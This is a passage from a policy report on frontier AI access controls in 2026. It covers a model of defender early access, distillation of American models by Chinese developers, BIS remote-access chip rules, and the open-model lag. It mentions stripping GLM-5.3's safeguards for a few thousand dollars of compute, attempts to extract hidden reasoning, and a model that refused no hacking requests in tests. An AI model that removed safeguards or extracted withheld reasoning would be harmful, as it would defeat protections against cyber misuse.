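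Two people told CNBC that the government began taking over decisions in July about who gets early access to frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The White House also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which receives reports of flaws found using AI, checks them, and passes them to the organizations that need to act.

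The selected defenders get ahead only if they finish their repairs before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the adversaries' rate, and τ the length of the early-access period in years. The chance that a defender finishes in the short interval between t and t + dt is μe<sup>−μt</sup>dt, and the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up all the intervals from 0 to τ gives the chance of finishing first:

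∫<sub>0</sub><sup>τ</sup> μe<sup>−(μ+λ)t</sup> dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

As an illustration, take μ = 4, λ = 2 and half a year of early access. Defenders then need three months on average and adversaries six. The chance that the defenders finish first is

4/6 × (1 − e<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 0.63

A longer period would hardly help, because the adversaries keep looking for a substitute. Doubling the period to a year raises the chance of success only to 67 percent, while keeping it at half a year and doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance to 79 percent. The government can therefore gain more by paying for repairs than by extending a restriction. In a worse example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, so a year of early access succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

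These chances are for a typical organization, so even at 63 percent, more than a third of organizations would on average still be unprotected when adversaries got their substitute or the public got the model.

There is little evidence on how fast defenders work. In July, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. Uren thought AI tools had probably found them. The many operators of Linux systems then had to install the repairs. Gold Eagle's announcement included no figures for how long repairs take.

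In *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center told Chen and LaMattina that she expected open models to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability in nine months to a year. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, defenders had less time than that.

### What can reverse the ranking

Fast adversaries are not enough to make releasing a model the better choice. In a simple version of Commey's model, where harm is proportional to what attackers can do, let H be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let G be the net benefit of everything else that release changes. Commey's result can then be rearranged to say that releasing the model is better than withholding it when

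G > H × ρ/(λ<sub>S</sub> + ρ)

Here ρ is a discount rate, set by Commey at 0.35, which makes harm in later years count for less. The fraction on the right is the share of the harm that withholding prevents by delaying the adversaries. If adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95, that share is 27 percent, and at a rate of 2 it falls to 15 percent. The faster they find substitutes, the less other benefit is needed to justify a release. But if G is negative, withholding is better no matter how fast they find them.

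Casual misuse can make G negative. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get a strong model, so a public release gives them almost all of the model's full value. When Commey tried many combinations of assumptions, the level of casual misuse affected the case for permanent control more than the adversaries' speed did. Permanent control was best in 2.5 percent of cases when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38 percent when it was in the highest quarter.

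The House Homeland Security Committee cites a possible example of such misuse. In September and October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The example would be stronger if the attack required an open model.

Removable safeguards can still reduce casual misuse. The committee says that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, which is little for a spy agency but may discourage a teenager. The cost of running a model may also discourage him, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. However, someone else can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy or sell access to it. The hardware requirement would also make it hard for a small hospital to run K3 on its own machines.

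Commey also counts a one-time loss, separate from ordinary misuse, because published weights cannot be recalled. Controlled access can fail too, if someone breaks into the developer's systems or if a government cuts off the developer's customers, as happened in June. Commey's baseline assumes these failures cause no loss, which favors controlled access, but he also tries higher values.

Finally, release protects fewer people if defenders do not use the model or install the repairs. Commey assumes that a large and varied group of defenders will find problems that a few selected partners miss. This is plausible for software, where a volunteer may know an obscure program better than anyone at Microsoft, but less so for pandemics. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defenses would take years. If defenders needed five years on average and adversaries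 six months, defenders would have at most a 9 percent chance of finishing first, however long the early-access period.

Commey combines these effects in a fuller version of the model and compares four policies. The welfare scores have no natural unit, and a score closer to zero is better:

| Policy | Welfare with baseline values | Share of 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
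| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with minimal safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Early access for defenders narrowly ranks first in the baseline, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. His results help show which assumptions matter, but they do not show that governments should favor open release.

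### When is a substitute good enough?

The most doubtful assumption is that a substitute is either adequate or not. Judging by the July tests, K3 was arguably good enough for a criminal who could try attacking many careless companies, but not for a spy who needed a new way into a well-run one. Each task therefore needs its own rates, and the comparison between adversaries and defenders may differ from task to task.

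Defenders may find an adequate substitute for the withheld model before attackers do, because they can often repair a flaw without being able to exploit it. If open models can find flaws several months before they can exploit them, withholding a stronger model delays attackers more than defenders, which reverses the advantage adversaries have in Commey's baseline. Defenders who need an exploit to get a repair funded would not benefit in this way.

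A restriction may also keep some of its effect after a partial substitute appears, rather than ending on a certain day. Attackers using a weaker model may succeed less often or at greater expense, so the restriction would still prevent some attacks. Commey says that including this would require an analysis with several levels of access.

The constant rates are unrealistic too. They imply that adversaries are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later week in which they are still looking. That may be reasonable for theft, but rival developers usually need months to catch up. Suppose that in the earlier illustration the substitute always arrived after exactly six months, instead of after six months on average. The chance that defenders finish first would then be

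1 − e<sup>−4 × 0.5</sup> ≈ 0.86

instead of 63 percent. Early access is therefore worth more when the lag is predictable. AISI's estimate of four to seven months might seem to give officials such a lag, but it compares the release dates of models with similar test results. It does not measure how long a criminal group takes to obtain a model and learn to attack with it, or how long a hospital takes to install its updates.

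Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot publishes weights, both can download them on the same day. Any advantage then depends on who can put them to use sooner. When Commey added the time this takes to his baseline, immediate release did better than early access only if defenders were faster than sophisticated adversaries.

### What each side would need to show

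Officials who want American companies to stop using Chinese models would need to show that using them does harm. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A hidden fault that exposed an American company's data, for example, would be much better evidence than a high score on hacking tests, because barring American businesses from using a model would not stop hackers from using it. Officials would also need to show that companies have a good alternative. The committee found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

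To tell whether withholding American models helps, developers and officials would need to know, for each dangerous ability, when attackers could first do the same thing with another model and when most of the exposed organizations had installed the fixes. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, which shows that early access helps find flaws, but that count doesn't measure how many computers were safer when GLM-5.3 came out.

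The signatories of the July statement would need to show that wider access adds protection. They could count the flaws that defenders outside the selected programs found with open models and repaired, and compare that with the number of attacks by people who could not have carried them out without those models. Hugging Face's investigation is one case on the defenders' side. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, but open-source software does not usually enable strangers to break into other software.

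Amodei's proposal to test every capable model before release would help with part of this, because testers can measure whether a model writes exploits and how easily people can remove its safeguards. Gold Eagle is better placed to find out how soon a hospital will install an update, which testers can't measure in a laboratory. It passes the reports of flaws it receives to the organizations that have to act, and it could record when they finish.

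## Distillation and rented chips: how Chinese developers kept up, and the measures of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models matched American ones that were four to seven months old, although their developers had far fewer chips. Chinese developers kept up partly by training their models on the answers of American ones and by renting American chips in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. In the autumn, American companies and officials tried to stop both practices. The more they succeed, the longer a limit on an American model will remain effective before someone in China offers a substitute.

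### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

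Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90 percent adds only 0.1. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer. Developers use the same formula to train a model on ordinary text, and the only difference in distillation is that another model wrote the text.

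Researchers first used "distillation" for a more exact method, in which the student model learns the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives two words similar probabilities, the student learns that too, whereas a written answer shows only the word chosen. A customer of a closed model usually gets just the text and has to collect more answers to make up for the missing information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on written answers, but most people use it.

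*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes an early case from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. For a November 2024 paper, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and had a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because one expensive query can be reused many times.

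So few examples can help because the student model has already learned a great deal. Qwen had learned languages, facts and some mathematics in its initial training, and o1's answers mainly trained it to work through hard problems. Even larger projects need little text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into another model, which is about 0.03 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

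DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into several Qwen models. Epoch AI gives the results, shown here as percentages:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
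| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's score in easier mathematics. In science, it lost almost all of R1's advantage over guessing, which would give 25 percent on GPQA's four-choice questions. Distillation seems to transfer methods better than knowledge, which a small model has little room to store.

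Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, has plenty of capacity to learn from a teacher model, but distillation has other limits that apply to large models too. A student learns only what the developer asked the teacher about, so a distilled model may do well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere. Epoch AI sees this pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones. Distillation could be one reason GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 both did badly on PortBench, CAISI's secret programming test.

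Reasoning is also hard to acquire from answers alone. Developers usually have to let a model attempt many problems and reward it for the attempts that succeed, a process called reinforcement learning. This takes a lot of computing power and many problems whose solutions a computer can check. The teacher's answers can give the student a better start, but the developer still has to do the reinforcement learning itself.

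Finally, a developer can't collect answers from a model it can't reach, such as Mythos Preview, or answers that a model's safeguards block. The Decoder suggested in July that this may be why K3 was so weak at writing exploits, but nobody has shown that it was.

### The accusations against Moonshot and others

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's answers. In September it tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot alone, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). That is more than 2,000 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. This would be more useful for training than the final answers because it includes the steps that led to them.

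If 23 million exchanges averaged 4,000 tokens each, they would contain about 92 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. That amount would still be under one percent of the text a developer needs for the initial training.

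Anthropic, which counted the 23 million exchanges, competes with Moonshot. Even if the count is accurate, Anthropic can see what its customers ask but not what they do with the answers, and some of the exchanges may have been ordinary programming work by Moonshot's staff.

In September the US government publicly adopted the accusation, charging Chinese companies with aggressive, targeted distillation of American models on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had raised the matter privately in July at meetings in Chengdu, where they warned Chinese regulators that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

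The Chinese officials had a point about the technique. As AsiaOne reports, distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, so a developer that ignores them may be breaking a contract. It is harder to say whether this is also stealing, since the customer paid for the answers. The complaint is stronger when the customer hides its identity or tries to extract reasoning that the model's developer withholds.

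Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, so that a smaller model could learn to do the planning.

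These documents are good evidence that the practice is common and that its users don't consider it shameful, but weaker evidence about the best Chinese models. The researchers published their methods, most of the student models were small, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old by February 2026. A developer that secretly used Claude to train its flagship would be unlikely to describe this in a paper. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese factories, but they contain no instruction to distill American models.

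### How much did distillation help?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own explanation. Washington's would mean that the chip controls worked and China got around them by copying, while crediting Chinese engineering makes the controls look much less successful and the Chinese companies look better to their investors.

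In April, Epoch AI asked how a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power could keep up. Chinese developers are roughly in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with less computing power can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on their models' answers. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both can train a model with half the computing power, the gap is still tenfold.

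Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers will invent better methods faster than American ones. A shortage of chips encourages them to take risks, and DeepSeek, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model needs to run and the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. But testing new methods also takes computing power, and most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments rather than to training the final models. American companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs.

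Copying methods is faster than inventing them. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team with limited information nearly reproduced it within seven months. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and Epoch AI very roughly estimates that R1 used a tenth as much computing. But American companies also read Chinese papers, and they can copy from open models more easily than anyone can copy from theirs. Even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

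Epoch AI expects distillation to help the poorer developer most, because the richer one has already paid to train the teacher model. The evidence on how much it helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the reason. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5. Voters preferred GPT-5 over the smaller model only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

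The two trends that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs and a halving of the computing needed every eight months, turn this into a rough number of months. If spending grows about as fast as computing, the leaders' effective computing, which counts better methods as extra chips, grows each year by a factor of

3.5 × 2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 9.9

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing and equally good methods would then be about a year behind. If distillation tripled what it could do with its chips, the remaining gap would be 3.3 times, and its lag would be

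12 × ln 3.3 / ln 9.9 ≈ 6 months

That is close to the measured lag, but the agreement may be partly luck. The threefold saving is an assumption, and computing has probably grown faster than spending, because the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling. Still, the calculation suggests how both sides could be partly right. Distillation might cut the lag in half, while a developer that couldn't copy and improve on other methods would be much more than a year behind.

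Epoch AI did not expect the gap to narrow much over the next two or three years, mainly because American companies were building data centers far faster than Chinese companies could get chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had himself said that the gap might be widening. Epoch AI added that American companies could also use their best models to speed up their research, an advantage that distilling public models would not remove.

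### Chips that China could buy, smuggle or rent

A Chinese developer can get chips from Chinese manufacturers, buy American ones with a license, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Z.ai has gone furthest with Chinese chips. By November it had partly switched on its own data center that uses them instead of Nvidia's, according to Constantin. China's chipmakers are still behind, and Epoch AI thought they would need years to expand production enough to close the gap in computing.

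Washington had made legal purchases easier in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS began to consider sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case. The seller must certify that the United States has enough supply and that producing the chips for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits.

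The largest known smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Chinese companies computing power on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also sending chips to China. Megaspeed's former head reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

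The investigation was slow. Commerce began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company. The case became a political scandal only in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

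Megaspeed's main business was legal whether or not it sent chips to China. The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 left computing power provided over a network outside the export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it would have been illegal to ship to Beijing.

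Renting was apparently essential for Moonshot. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. If so, K3, like R1, was built on American chips that the controls allowed its developer to use, and it doesn't show that China can do without them.

### The rule of November 19

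BIS published its answer in draft on November 16, the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia that was to include a meeting with Xi Jinping. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect three days later. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said he had never seen that before. The arrangement looked like a rebuke to the Commerce Department over Megaspeed.

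The rule controls the supply of chips to data centers rather than treating chip rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

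| Who needs a license | For what | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data center that will provide significant computing to Chinese companies | Each shipment or transfer, anywhere in the world | November 19, 2026 |
| Data centers that already provided such computing before the rule | Continuing the service | Within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 |
| Exporters to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Advanced AI chips, whatever the data center's customers | November 19, 2026 |

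BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up with someone else. Companies with an American parent don't need a license for these countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Online shops and social media companies, including Chinese ones, may also use the chips to recommend products and posts, because BIS considers that use less dangerous.

News reports disagreed about when companies had to comply. ABC News wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses. The rule itself gives the 90 days to data centers that were already serving Chinese customers. Those that continue without a license after that "face future export restrictions." Some shipments already on their way got a separate 30-day period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim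 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still change the rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS introduced in 2023. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

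Cornelißen similarly puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. BIS adds up the chips in data centers linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several buildings.

How much could a Chinese developer still do with 760 chips? DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million hours of chip time, on chips about as fast as the H100. With 760 of them, this would take

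2,800,000 / 760 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run of 2025, needed about 4.5 times as much computing and would take almost two years. The limit therefore leaves room for a good model of late 2024, but not for one that could compete at the end of 2026. It would also make it harder to serve customers. At the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for K3, 760 H100s would run about a dozen copies at most.

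A developer could still serve customers from many small, unlinked data centers, because copies of a model don't need to communicate. Training is much harder to split across such sites, so the rule should restrict training more than use.

Enforcement will depend largely on the data center operators. BIS requires them to find out who owns and controls their customers, but the Megaspeed case showed how slowly an investigation can move when chips change hands between companies in several countries. An operator that already has its chips mainly risks being denied more, which matters less if it has all the chips it wants. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's claims about the legal position of data centers that served Chinese customers in the past, because some of those claims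 are contestable.

The rule extended BIS's control over chips to those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also removed the AI Diffusion framework from the regulations, including the export category for model weights, which was BIS's only standing control on finished models. BIS had promised in May 2025 to remove the framework but had left the text in place for 18 months.

### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

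A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported the first signs that the American measures were slowing Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so, two people said. One blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

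Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains its models on chips it rents abroad. It usually puts out a major release about every six months. If it lost all access to overseas computing, it would expect to need a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot was already trying to rent more chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The limit applies everywhere, including Europe, but exporters don't need a license for every shipment there as they now do for Malaysia.

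A person familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. If two companies make their models harder to copy, a developer can distill the next best one. Washington faced the same problem when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. The safeguards may still be worth having, since Moonshot presumably had a reason to prefer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they will work much better if every leading American company adopts them.

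These details about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed people, and neither company had confirmed them. A company that is late with a model may also prefer to blame Washington rather than its own engineers. The new rule took effect only on November 19 and gave existing data centers three more months, so it can't explain why Z.ai missed its November date. At most, the missed date is evidence about the effect of distillation safeguards. The longer delays are forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of overseas chips. The rule doesn't require that, since BIS could grant licenses and smaller rentals remain legal.

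Public statements from other companies support this. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud growth would slow before recovering in 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), an analyst at Counterpoint Research attributes the slowdown to the chip controls. Meanwhile, data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19. Such a small drop could have other causes, but the loss of Chinese demand probably contributed.

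On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. It says a new design lets the model perform as well as others with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, American pressure has again pushed a Chinese developer toward a more efficient method, as the first chip controls did with DeepSeek. But Z.ai has an obvious interest in presenting a stopgap as an advance.

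### The gap in early December

On December 3, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a version of the company's scores that can be compared over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models, so China's lead over the United States in open models was also about three months.

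Raschka also calculated how far behind several open models were on the day their developers published the weights:

| Model | Developer | Lag at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag between the Chinese models in this table and the frontier shrinks steadily, from 130 days to 64. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and a lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had already grown from 64 days to 93 in a month. If no open model beat it before July 2027, when Kimi K4 might appear, the lag would reach ten months. Z.ai and others will probably release something better before then, but a few late models could quickly undo two years of catching up.

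Three months is probably an underestimate. In July, an index from the same company showed a much shorter lag for K3 than Epoch's did. Raschka compares only publicly available models, which leaves out Anthropic's Mythos models, and he notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Epoch's latest available figures are three months older. On September 1, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one on Epoch's index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The gap had averaged eight points from January to May. American models had been gaining one to two points a month, so a five-point gap would correspond to a lag of two and a half to five months.

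Mozilla, which promotes open software, made its own estimate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is then

5.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model about four and a half months older, which also fits these figures. The various methods therefore put the best Chinese open model about three to five months behind the closed frontier in the autumn of 2026. This gap is a little smaller than in the spring, but the estimates differ from each other by more than that change.

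There is little independent evidence of how well the two other Chinese models released in November perform. Raschka's comparison doesn't include GLM-5.4, so for now the only evidence that it matches much larger models is Z.ai's own claim. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivaled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not publish the model's weights.

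If other Chinese developers also keep their best models closed, the lag of open models will no longer show how far behind China is. A Chinese model that runs only on its developer's machines would give officials less reason to worry about criminals, but just as much reason to worry about China's armed forces. CAISI could also no longer download the model to test it.

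## May to November 2026: Beijing's own worries, calls to slow down, and the summits

Chinese companies have mostly published models as good as the American ones soon afterward, but nothing obliges them to, and in the summer of 2026 their government considered stopping them. People who oppose withholding American models usually assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing comparable ones.

### Beijing worries about Mythos

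Chinese officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented that the company denied China even ordinary use of it, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, citing Reuters, reports that they feared Washington could use the model to exploit software flaws against China. Chinese officials had no way to test Mythos, whereas American officials, who have the same fear about Chinese hackers, can download and test most Chinese models.

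Project Glasswing's repairs also protect Chinese computers that run the same software. But Chinese companies can't use Mythos to search their own products, and an American spy agency that found a flaw in those products would have little reason to report it. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Withholding a model can therefore make a rival look harder for a substitute. Commey assumes in his calculations that the speed of that search is fixed.

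In the weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, Chinese officials were also preparing to retaliate if the United States acted first. They considered sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a list of restricted entities. This would have had little effect on Anthropic, since it doesn't operate in China.

### A proposal to keep the best Chinese models at home

Reuters reported on July 7 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the preceding weeks and discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed, including unreleased ones. Officials also considered treating the theft or transfer of protected AI technology as a national security offense, and tightening control over who may fund AI start-ups.

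The most detailed proposal came from a panel of experts in May. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which The Decoder describes:

| Kind of model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic open-source tools | Registration only |
| Advanced technology | Security review |
| The most sensitive frontier models | No public release, or use only inside China |

The Decoder says China was copying Washington's approach, but the panel met before the June order against Anthropic. Mythos Preview, announced in April, may have been a stronger influence. The three tiers were the experts' suggestion, not a draft law. Their effect would depend on where officials drew the line between the second and third tiers. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai deliberately trained to find software flaws, could plausibly have fallen on either side.

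Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before its release or deciding who could use it, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). They might still have done either in an urgent case. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

Trivium China, a research firm, gives two reasons why Beijing might want such a procedure. If a Chinese company published a model as good as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. Criminals could also use it against other countries, which would then blame China. Anyone can download an open model's weights, including China's enemies, but the first risk is easy to overlook in Washington, where officials mostly discuss Chinese open models as a danger to Americans.

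As of July, officials had not settled the scope or timing of any limits, which might apply only to future models. No such limits are publicly known to have followed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the Reuters report and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 by September. If Beijing adopted limits privately, they didn't stop these releases. Alibaba, which took part in the talks, did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, but it had also withheld those of earlier Max models, so the decision is weak evidence of government pressure.

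### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot chose to remove cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

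Without the material, the model failed 19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5 percent, but it kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the earlier model. Hacking depends heavily on understanding code and carrying out long tasks, and Moonshot could not remove those abilities without ruining the model for programmers. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks and refused no requests.

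Removing training material is harder to reverse than refusal training, because restoring the missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and training the model on it. This is still quite possible, because a lot of writing about hacking is public.

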